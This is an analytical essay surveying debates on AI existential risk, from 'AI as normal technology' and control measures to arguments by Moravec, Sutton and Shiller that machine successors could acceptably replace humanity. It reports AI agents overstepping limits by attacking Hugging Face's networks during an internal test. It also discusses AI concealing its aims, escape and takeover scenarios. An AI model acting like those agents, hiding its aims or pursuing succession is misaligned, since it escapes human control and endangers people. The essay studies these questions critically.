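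Britain's National Risk Register, by contrast, is meant to help emergency planners prepare for events that might happen within a few years. Its 2025 edition assesses 89 risks, including pandemics, cyberattacks and failures of the electricity grid, and has no separate entry for AI. The 2023 edition briefly mentioned AI as a "chronic", or long-term, risk and listed two possible harms: more misinformation and, if Britain handled the technology badly, lower economic competitiveness. Neither edition includes replacement by machines in any of its three senses. In 2025 the government moved long-term risks to a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

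The register also uses a far lower threshold for catastrophe than Bostrom does. An event that kills more than 1,000 people in Britain qualifies for its highest impact category. Planners can estimate how many hospital beds such an event would require and check the estimate against earlier floods and epidemics. They have no earlier cases of machines replacing humanity to check against, and an emergency plan would be of little use if the people meant to carry it out were no longer in charge.

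## The view that AI is an ordinary technology and no separate catastrophe

Emergency planners struggle to prepare for machines replacing humans because it has no precedent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think AI itself has many precedents, such as electricity and the internet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades rather than years, and that people can keep control of it without a scientific breakthrough. They worry less about AI taking over than about people using it to gain money and power at others' expense.

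Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have slow effects even if it progresses rapidly. The word "normal" has misled many readers into thinking that they consider AI trivial or about to stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's view of their thesis. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the systems they describe would be close to AGI, which hardly anyone would call normal. The objection is fair, but their argument does not depend on the word.

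### Capability and power

According to the second-species argument, power comes from superior intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. Like the critics who credit human dominance to culture, they think people get most of this power from tools and knowledge. They regard AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who have AI to help them, and they see no useful sense in which the AI would be more intelligent than those people.

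In this view, a capable system cannot escape human control until it also has power, which people can withhold. A program that is brilliant at choosing investments has no power over a bank until someone gives it an account and permission to trade. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to get power anyway, so they care most about its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep dangerous amounts of power away from capable systems, whatever aims those systems have.

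People working with AI can match AI alone only if they contribute something. In chess they no longer do, since a grandmaster can hardly do better than play the moves a computer recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but think that few real-world tasks reward extreme speed as chess does. Breaking into computer networks may be one, because an attacker who finds a weakness first can use it before anyone fixes it. People who rely on AI to defend them against a hostile AI also need their own AI to act in their interests.

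Based on this view of human ability, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the AI takeover scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that forecasters owe their skill to training and tools rather than evolution, and that extra computation soon stops helping when events are partly random. Their answer explains why there is a limit, but not why teams of human forecasters should already be close to it.

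The prediction about persuasion covers only persuading people to act against their own interests. A chatbot that raised more money for charity than a professional fundraiser would not refute it, because people often give to charity willingly. This limit also makes the prediction less reassuring, because an AI that needed a laboratory or a warehouse would not have to persuade anyone to act against their own interests if it could pay people to run one.

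### Why better models change little at first

A new AI method has to become a product, users have to learn what the product is good for, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Each stage takes time. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly forty years, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, an American maker of hospital software, sold a tool that warned doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Self-driving cars needed two decades of careful trials on real roads because their mistakes can hurt people,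 while AlphaZero, which could lose games without harming anyone, taught itself chess in hours.

Reliability is a separate obstacle from ability. Suppose two systems each answer 90 per cent of customers' questions correctly. If one always fails on questions about refunds, the company can send those to a person, but if the other fails unpredictably, somebody has to check every answer. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a 2026 paper on AI agents that Kapoor and Narayanan helped write proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind.

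Slow adoption is the part of Kapoor and Narayanan's case that has held up best. AI systems improved quickly through 2026, but most large firms were still reorganising around them, and the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument about jobs even though he considers AI's dangers far from normal. His essay, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), prompted a reply from Kapoor and Narayanan. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes slow adoption and five of their other claims. One good reason to doubt the comparison with electricity is that an AI that learned a company's habits might do much of the reorganising itself, which a motor could not do in a factory, though the AI would still have to deal with regulators and reluctant staff.

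Slow adoption is also weak evidence that AI is safe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan grant that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal does not need to retrain a workforce or persuade a board.

Proponents of this view also claimed that the risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when companies develop it. That claim is now much weaker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had adopted them. AI companies are the first users of their own systems and may give them difficult tasks with little supervision, so the caution of hospitals and banks offers no protection at that stage.

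### Control through ordinary institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that people must either give a machine perfect aims or approve its every action. Good aims are hard to verify, and a person who has to approve thousands of actions will soon approve them without looking. Engineers have many methods in between, which include:

- *Least privilege:* a system gets only the access it needs for its task.
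- *Monitoring:* people or simpler programs watch for unusual behaviour and step in when they see it.
- *Circuit breakers:* the system stops automatically when it crosses a limit.
- *Reversible actions:* people have time to undo a mistake.

An AI that pays a company's bills, for example, might have permission to pay only known suppliers, up to £5,000 at a time, with a day's delay before the money leaves. It could not empty the account even if it tried. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more of their work designing and supervising arrangements like this, much as factory workers moved from handling materials to running machines.

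They expect companies to adopt such controls mainly because badly controlled AI loses money. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in self-driving cars, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and lost their self-driving businesses. But they admit that social media went differently. When a car crashes, everyone can see who made it, whereas researchers still argue about whether social media feeds have made teenagers unhappy. AI will have some uses where harm is easy to trace and others where it is not. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although Hendrycks's argument about competition is most persuasive there.

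Narayanan and Kapoor answer the argument from goals by saying that a dangerously literal machine would fail long before anyone gave it power. If a robot ordered to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from the shop, its owners would switch it off and redesign it, not put it in charge of the economy. This answer works against a machine that misunderstands what people want, but not against one that conceals its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, because developers can inspect a system's internals and use other AI systems to test it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique by a writer who uses the name oliviahelens, holds that control will need real technical progress on alignment. Both sides would probably accept that today's methods catch some deception, but they disagree about whether those methods will improve as fast as AI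 systems' ability to deceive.

The Hugging Face attack is the best test so far of control by ordinary means, and the evidence from it is mixed. According to Rao, security specialists saw a familiar failure in which a company had left credentials exposed and given software too many privileges. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) also treats the attack as an ordinary kind of accident. If this is right, better use of least privilege might have prevented the attack, which supports the remedy that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But one of the world's richest AI companies, with its reputation at stake, had not applied that remedy properly. This counts against their expectation that companies will adopt such safeguards mainly out of commercial self-interest.

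The public also learned the details only because OpenAI chose to release them. Platformer notes that American law did not require it to disclose so much. Aviation became safe partly because independent investigators examine crashes whether or not the airline agrees. The United States does not yet have a comparable institution for AI companies, so the claim that ordinary institutions can control AI depends partly on institutions that still need to be built.

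### Speculative risks and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and research might show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course to hit or not, and more measurements could settle which. Nuclear war is different, because no amount of measurement now will show whether a future crisis gets out of hand.

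The distinction is useful, but it does not justify giving the risk a low priority. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is either 20 per cent or zero, and the two possibilities look equally likely. Anyone who has to decide today faces a 10 per cent risk. Astronomers could wait for more observations of the asteroid YR4 because it would not arrive for seven years and the observations would cost very little, but the evidence that settles the question for AI might come only from a catastrophe.

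Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such calculations because AI has no set of similar past events to estimate the odds from. They prefer measures that would help whichever side is right, many of which come under "resilience", a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Governments could protect whistleblowers, require companies to report accidents, and help hospitals and power companies find faults in their software. The alternative is non-proliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few hands through licences or bans on openly released models. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those few models leaked or failed.

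They take their main historical lesson from computer security. When programs became far better than unaided people at finding software faults, governments did not ban them, and defenders used them to repair their systems first. The American government did try to restrict encryption in the 1990s and investigated a programmer for releasing his software, but it gave way, and online banking now depends on encryption. These cases show that a technology useful to criminals may help everyone else more. But in these cases, as with Kurzweil's computer viruses, people could survive the early mistakes and learn from them.

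Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures against one danger make another worse. Releasing a model openly lets a small hospital test its defences and keeps a handful of companies from controlling the technology. But if the model later turned out to be dangerous, nobody could recall the copies. A government worried about inequality would therefore encourage open releases, while one worried about an AI takeover would forbid them, and a compromise might not prevent either danger.

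The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority* (2026) objects that resilience is worthless if humanity is extinct. That is true of recovery plans, but resilience also includes preventive measures, such as secure power stations and careful checks on DNA orders, that would make it harder for an AI to seize control or kill people. The more practical problem is that governments have done so little to build resilience. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call the official response "underwhelming" and blame it partly on the American state's difficulty in passing laws, funding programmes and coordinating its agencies. They concede that restrictions on a few companies look tempting by comparison because a president can impose them alone. Resilience remains a good policy, but countries cannot rely on measures they have not funded.

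### Escaped programs and escaped viruses

In September 2026, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, compared the threat of an AI with that of a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions. "It is no contest," he said. "The worry is the virus" (Broad and Metz, 2026, *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*).

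Etzioni's judgement was reasonable for the present. Viruses already kill millions of people, and they have escaped from laboratories. In 1978 a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school died of smallpox that probably came from a laboratory in the same building. Nobody has shown that an escaped AI could kill on a similar scale. But Etzioni was comparing two ways for millions to die, and humanity could survive a loss of that size. The main argument for ranking AI above pandemics is that the harm could be permanent, which his comparison does not address.

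By the time he spoke, an AI escape was no longer purely hypothetical. In *Fragments*, a software engineer's notes, Fowler (2026) had likened the Hugging Face attack and three similar incidents at Anthropic to a virus getting out of a laboratory. The likeness is imperfect, because an escaped virus no longer needs the laboratory. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents in the Hugging Face attack reached other people's networks but never copied themselves off OpenAI's own computers, so OpenAI could still have switched them off.

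Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who supports AI regulation, questions whether AI is the right thing to fear. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) treats risk as the product of a hazard, the value of what it threatens, and how vulnerable that is. If AI helps someone design a deadly virus or sets off nuclear weapons, he counts the virus or the weapons as the hazard, not the AI. He argues that someone would probably have designed the virus later without AI, so people serious about extinction should demand better public health and disarmament rather than talk only about AI.

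Benthall's advice is sound, but AI can increase the danger as well as bring the date forward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten laboratories can make such a virus and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of releasing it in a given year. The total risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If AI enables 10,000 people to make the same virus and each is just as careful, the risk rises almost a thousandfold, to nearly 1 in 10. Benthall also recognises that a machine that set out to dominate humanity would be a different kind of threat. He would study that threat by looking at the machine's need for energy and spare parts, which people could sabotage.

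### Limits on the machines themselves

All these arguments allow that AI may become extremely capable. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, doubts that language models can get there. They learn mostly from text, which leaves out a great deal of what a child learns by looking and touching. He also argues that they cannot plan reliably because they produce answers one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of sending the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays on course is

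*(1 − e)ⁿ*

With an error rate of 1 per cent and 500 pieces, the chance is less than 1 per cent.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the system never corrects them. Systems in 2026 run the programs they have written, detect failed tests and try again, and can finish tasks that involve many thousands of pieces, so this version of the argument is now much weaker. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, since robots still struggle with tasks such as folding laundry. But he is criticising one method. He expects machines to surpass people eventually and works on designs that learn from video, so his view implies that the danger will come later and from different machines.

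David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, doubts that AI could rapidly improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that such growth would be extraordinary and that defenders of the idea have given too little evidence for it. One of his reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of components on a chip now takes about eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Each improvement a machine made to itself might likewise be harder than the last.

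Another of his reasons is that the slowest part of a process limits the whole. Suppose that AI does a share *f* of research work *s* times faster, while the rest takes as long as before. The overall pace then rises by a factor of

*1 / (1 − f + f/s)*

If AI does half the work ten times faster, research as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, the pace would only double. This helps explain why nobody has yet shown a sustained doubling in the pace of AI research, even though AI companies can hand over much of their programming to their systems.

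Thorstad's scepticism therefore stands for now, but the same formula implies that a long period of modest gains could come before a sudden one. If machines did their share instantly, research would go twice as fast when they did half of the work, ten times as fast at 90 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. A shortage of chips or the time needed for experiments could still hold it back. In the guide to their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because the main limits lie outside the machine and it could not remove them by redesigning itself. But they add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if such self-improvement arrives. A takeover might not require self-improvement, since very many copies of a system no cleverer than an expert could also be dangerous.

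Sherman Xie, who teaches management at Zhejiang University of Technology in China, gives two reasons why AI cannot replace humans in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them* (2025). First, AI is only part of the control centre of an automated system, which also needs sensors and moving parts. Second, AI has "instrumental rationality", the ability to find means to an end, but lacks "value rationality", the ability to judge which ends are worth having. Xie therefore regards AI as a tool, like a stone axe, but one that could destroy humanity if misused.

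Some of Xie's supporting claims are out of date. He wrote that language models work only in virtual space and cannot directly affect the real world, but software agents now operate computers that businesses depend on. His point about sensors and moving parts is stronger, since a machine that cannot handle physical objects would have trouble maintaining a power station.

Xie argues that AI will never replace us because it has no values and so cannot judge the ends it pursues. At most, this shows that AI cannot take over everything that gives human life its worth. Humans could still die out and leave such machines running. Bostrom's argument from goals describes much the same kind of machine, and he fears it because it would be very good at achieving ends it cannot judge.

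### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It expressed a common complaint that biased software already affects who gets a job or a loan, and that time spent on imaginary disasters might be taken from its victims. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper about how people assess large risks in public, replied that we can care about both present harms and future disasters, and about the connections between them.

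Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about extinction from AI make people less concerned about its immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they reported three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, and others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about present harms such as bias. Participants were also much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

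These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry, but they don't show how institutions behave. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A legislator may be sincerely concerned about both biased hiring software and extinction, but her committee might have time for only one bill before the election. Reading a few headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage. To measure an effect on budgets or laws, researchers would have to compare similar governments that heard very different amounts about extinction, which would be difficult because the debate is international.

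The same review cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. In contrast, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into its premises and finds them largely unsupported, because attention to current harms has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. But interest of every kind in AI has grown enormously, and attention to present harms might have grown even faster without talk of extinction.

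*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and other kinds. Many measures do address both. For instance, an inspector who can examine a company's models might find discrimination as well as deception. The two aims conflict when a policy reduces one danger but worsens another, as restrictions on open models may do. Critics who point to such a policy have a much better case than those who object to any talk of extinction.

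### Who gains from the warnings

Critics who suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger point to recruitment as well as valuations. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an advisory council at OpenAI, dismissed the extinction arguments as science fiction and said they help the companies recruit certain kinds of people. Benthall noted that the warnings of September 2026 came when AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

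Coxon, who lost his Anthropic shares by resigning, anticipated this charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote in a post quoted by The Washington Times (2026), adding that executives tend to sound calmer in the press than in private. Fortune (2026) counted his resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety at the leading companies since 2023. Several executives have also endorsed slowing development, which could cost their companies money if they mean it.

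Some critics offer a different explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Broad and Metz quote Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, who was at Oxford when many of these fears took shape there. He thinks that believers interpret every event in the light of a story more than a decade old. If he is right, believers did not invent the danger to sell shares, because they believed in it before they had anything to sell. An old belief may still be a prejudice, but some people have changed their minds. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He is not an independent witness, because he belonged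 to the same circle, but his statement was a change from his earlier view.

Companies can both believe a warning about AI and profit from it. Their interests matter most when they propose a remedy. A large company could afford a licence that would put a small competitor out of business, and might sincerely think the licence made everyone safer. A legislator could test the company's motives by asking whether it would accept rules that gave it no advantage, such as liability for the damage its own agents cause.

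## The view that machine successors would be acceptable or good

In most arguments about AI risk, both sides want to prevent human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor share that goal with Yudkowsky and Soares, though they disagree about nearly everything else. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast about existential risk. It found that the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, reach opposite conclusions about the danger, although both treat extinction as unacceptable.

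Defenders of the successor view reject the assumption, shared by LeCun and Yampolskiy, that it would be bad for machines to replace humanity. They think that if worthy machines took our place, the end of humanity might be no worse than the passing of a generation, and might even be an improvement.

### Machines as children

Moravec welcomed intelligent machines because he regarded them as descendants. In *The Universal Robot*, he wrote that people have a biological heredity, carried by DNA, and a cultural one, passed on through example, language, books and, lately, machines. He thought that culture already held far more information than our genes, and that intelligent robots would let it carry on without biology. They would learn our skills and absorb our values, so we could think of them as the children of our minds. Libraries would keep a record of our DNA, but the DNA would matter much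 less. In *Mind Children*, he wrote that it would find itself "out of a job".

The amount of information something holds is a poor measure of whether it is our descendant. A telephone directory for the whole world would hold more information than a human genome, but nobody would consider it a worthy successor to humanity. The comparison with children is attractive only if the machines have minds. Moravec believed they would, because he saw the beginnings of awareness in the internal models that robots use to simulate their surroundings.

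Moravec did not want the machines to kill anyone. He expected industry to move into space and Earth to become a nature preserve, which the machines would subsidise. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he proposed letting people become machines only if they gave up their vote, state income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get enough money to set up a home in space. Everyone else would stay on Earth in comfort. In this future, machines would therefore exist in place of humans only beyond Earth, where no humans live.

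Moravec expected any being in space that fell behind its neighbours to end up as raw material for one of them, and he thought this might routinely happen to people who left Earth too late. Only the laws that people had built into the robot companies would protect those who stayed. He admitted that these laws would matter less as the companies' distant branches redesigned themselves without human voters to direct them.

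### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
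2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that either AI or AI-enhanced people will succeed us. Hinton could accept most of this, since it is close to the second-species argument, with an added explanation of why nobody will prevent the outcome. But Sutton, unlike Hinton, is pleased by the prospect. He ranks the arrival of designed minds with the formation of the stars and the origin of life, and the abstract of his talk *The future of AI* recommends meeting it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

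Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good, and Sutton accepts that it could go badly. He told Patel that we can choose whether to see the machines as our offspring or as strangers. Patel answered that kinship would not be enough, because the Nazis were human too and we would be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be like them. Sutton replied that most people have little influence over the world, and that he considers the current situation "pretty bad". A bad situation is a reason to want change, but not to accept whatever change comes. As Patel pointed out, a Russian who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what the revolutionaries were planning.

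Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces a press interview in which Sutton also compares AI to a child, asking whether parents would want a button to turn their child off if it did the wrong thing. They would not, but a child grows up among adults of similar strength, and the police can stop one who becomes violent. A closer comparison would be a couple planning to have a child more powerful than everyone else combined, and their neighbours would reasonably want a say in that.

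When the interviewer asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But people usually object to being murdered for reasons other than protecting their DNA.

Sutton did tell Patel that change should be voluntary, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. If nobody can stop succession, people who object to it have no way to refuse. They would have to hope that the machines left them alone, which would depend on the machines' goals. Yet Sutton opposes central control of AI. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) describes a talk in which he proposed "decentralized cooperation" instead of a common purpose. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he warned at an earlier event against keeping AI agents in an inferior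 position. Cooperation may well work between parties that need each other, but his fourth step implies that the machines would eventually stop needing us.

### How many people agree

Some other influential people hold views similar to Sutton's. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's account of a party in 2015 at which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, thinks the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor". *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium he organised on the idea. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the guests that he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella said that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

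Other statements are harder to interpret. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system. Émile Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace us. He may have meant that, but machines could also travel to the stars while people stayed at home, as Moravec imagined.

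Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports that many people she met in San Francisco consider rule by a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes. One of them, who works at a large AI company, said he would prefer something else but saw no alternative, and mostly feared that everyone would die. This view reflects resignation rather than approval, and it is more about whether humans stay in control than whether they continue to exist.

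Recent American surveys have measured fear of AI better than support for succession. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Although 27 per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6 per cent of voters named AI among their two most important issues. The rest would not necessarily welcome extinction, since someone can expect a disaster, dread it and still put the cost of living first. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of American adults thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. Neither survey shows how many people would accept replacement by machines that were conscious, kind and happy.

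### Shiller's argument

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the most careful argument for the successor view. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. We will be able to leave out many of the faults that spoil human lives, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
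3. Artificial creatures could therefore have much better lives than humans.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and would support these better lives more efficiently than they support ours.
5. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
6. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, at a comparatively small cost to the people alive.
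7. We should therefore bring about our own extinction and leave our resources to artificial creatures.

Shiller calls the fifth step the Future Beneficence Principle and defends it with an example. Suppose a country can either burn its coal or leave it in the ground. The decision will affect who meets whom and when they have children, so within a century or two each choice would produce a different population. People in the hotter world cannot complain that the coal made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. Most of us still think it would be wrong to burn the coal for a small gain. Shiller infers that we should care how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be. If it is wrong to choose a much worse future for a small gain, he sees no good reason to refuse a much better one that requires only a small sacrifice.

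Someone could answer that the hotter world contains misery, whereas a future of ordinary human lives may be good enough. On this view, we have to avoid creating bad lives but need not create the best possible ones. Shiller replies that nearly every large policy will have some bad effects in the far future, so if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything. This shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count for enough to require humanity to give up its own future.

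The claim that we would lose little by going extinct is also doubtful. Many people care about having children and grandchildren more than almost anything else. Shiller rules out force and suicide, and says that people may have a right to natural children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing". But if everyone is free to refuse, a single community that kept having children could keep humanity going indefinitely.

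Shiller replies to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be far more varied than we are, and that we might keep a "token number" of people in small communities. This concession weakens the case for extinction. A community of 10,000 is about one eight-hundred-thousandth of the present population, so if its members lived as people do now, removing them would free almost no resources for anyone else.

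Moravec's plan makes the competition for resources look even less necessary. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and machines could use much of the rest without taking any farmland. Shiller's argument may show that we have a reason to create artificial creatures with excellent lives, but it would justify our disappearing to make room for them only if there were nowhere else to put them.

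Shiller considers two other objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection give our lives depth. He answers that we could design creatures with whatever imperfections were good for them, and that human life is unlikely to contain the ideal amount of something like cancer by chance. The second is that medicine could improve humans instead. He thinks it would be easier to start from scratch than to repair a body that was never designed for repair, and that even perfect humans would need a lot of food and space. Both replies are good if his assumptions about our power to design minds are true. But that power would include a solution to alignment, since developers would have to give the machines good characters and ensure that those characters lasted. Even someone who accepts the whole argument should therefore oppose building a machine like the one Hinton describes, which gets rid of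 people to reduce carbon dioxide.

He also allows that readers may treat the argument as a *reductio* and reject at least one premise because they find the conclusion unacceptable. He suggests they might deny that we can create or recognise artificial minds, find something irreplaceable in humanity, or hold that we owe future generations very little.

### What a disaster leaves behind

Bostrom defines existential disasters in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life". An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential disaster because it would leave no intelligent life behind. If machines killed everyone and went on to flourish, just as many people would die, but this might not be an existential disaster because intelligent life would continue.

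Of the technologies usually listed as dangers, only AI raises the question of whether what replaces us could be acceptable or good. A virus or nuclear fallout that killed everyone would not create a culture afterwards, and grey goo (self-replicating nanomachines) would outlive us but have no minds. We can judge how bad these disasters would be from how many people would die and whether anyone could rebuild, but for AI we also have to evaluate the machines that would outlive us.

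Bostrom's categories of existential disaster also include the "crunch", in which human life continues but people never develop into "posthumans", beings with capacities far beyond ours. Under this scheme, it would be an existential disaster if people lived happily for a million years with roughly today's technology, but the death of every human might not be one if the right machines survived. Anyone who finds this absurd has a good reason to prefer the definition that refers to humanity.

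The word "Earth-originating" is also a problem for supporters of the successor view. Bostrom's list of disasters includes conquest by aliens. Even wise and happy conquerors would not be Earth-originating, so their survival would not count. But if successors matter because they think and feel, their origin should make no difference. If origin does matter, preferring human successors to machines is much like preferring machines from Earth to aliens.

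### Whether anyone would benefit

Machines that felt nothing might fill the world and carry on science and conversation without anyone being better off. In terms of welfare, this would be as bad as the asteroid. Leslie doubted that computers would ever be conscious, and he had few other grounds for objecting to replacement. He rejected the theory that, since possible future people have no right to be born, extinction would be no tragedy. Shiller cites him among the philosophers who think we have reason to create happy people.

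On consciousness, Shiller replies that artificial neurons can increasingly do what real ones do. If we connected enough of them in the right way, the resulting creature would behave like us for similar reasons, and we would be under great pressure to think it had experiences. We already reason this way about animals. But the argument is weaker for language models, which learned to produce talk about feelings from what people had written about their own. A model that outputs "I am sad" may only be continuing a familiar pattern, and developers could train it to output the opposite.

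Scientists have no accepted test for whether a machine is conscious. In 2023 a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists listed features that leading theories associate with consciousness and looked for them in AI systems. They found no strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their list depends on those theories, which have conflicting implications for machines. According to global workspace theory, consciousness comes from sharing information widely within a system, which a computer could do. According to integrated information theory, it depends on the physical structure of the system, so an ordinary computer would have hardly any, whatever program it ran. In 2025 *Nature* published an experiment that supporters of the two theories had helped to design, and the results contradicted parts of both.

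Scott Alexander takes up the same problem in *Should The Future Be Human?* He notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, that current AIs have nothing like them, and that it is unclear whether artificial minds would need them. Without a test for consciousness, researchers have also asked experts for forecasts. Several named participants in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), including the philosophers David Chalmers and Patrick Butlin, have written about whether machines could be conscious. They know the subject well, but their forecasts cannot settle whether any particular machine has experiences, and people who choose to study machine consciousness may take the possibility more seriously than other scientists do.

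The case for replacement can survive uncertainty about whether machines would be conscious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine future would contain ten times as much welfare as a human one if the machines were conscious, and none if they were not. At a 20 per cent chance of consciousness, the machine future has twice the expected welfare of the human one. Someone who cared only about expected welfare would accept an 80 per cent chance of a universe with nobody in it. Most people would refuse that gamble, and even someone who favours replacement should prefer to wait. If the future could last for millions of years, spending another century finding out whether machines can feel would use up very little of it.

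### People who do not agree to go

All the defenders of succession discussed so far would prefer it to happen peacefully. But the "we" in Shiller's conclusion refers to a species, and a species cannot give consent. If 99 per cent of people decided to have no children, the remaining 80 million would still not have consented to being replaced. If a few companies built the successors and governments did not intervene, hardly anyone would have consented.

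A peaceful replacement could also be less voluntary than it looked. People might have fewer children because machines had bid up the price of land and housing, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Nobody would have used force, but humanity would be shrinking because people were poor, not because they had chosen to make way for machines. The decline would be voluntary only if people could stop it. For that they would need secure incomes, land of their own and enough political power to reverse course, so humans would have to stay in control while humanity was dying out.

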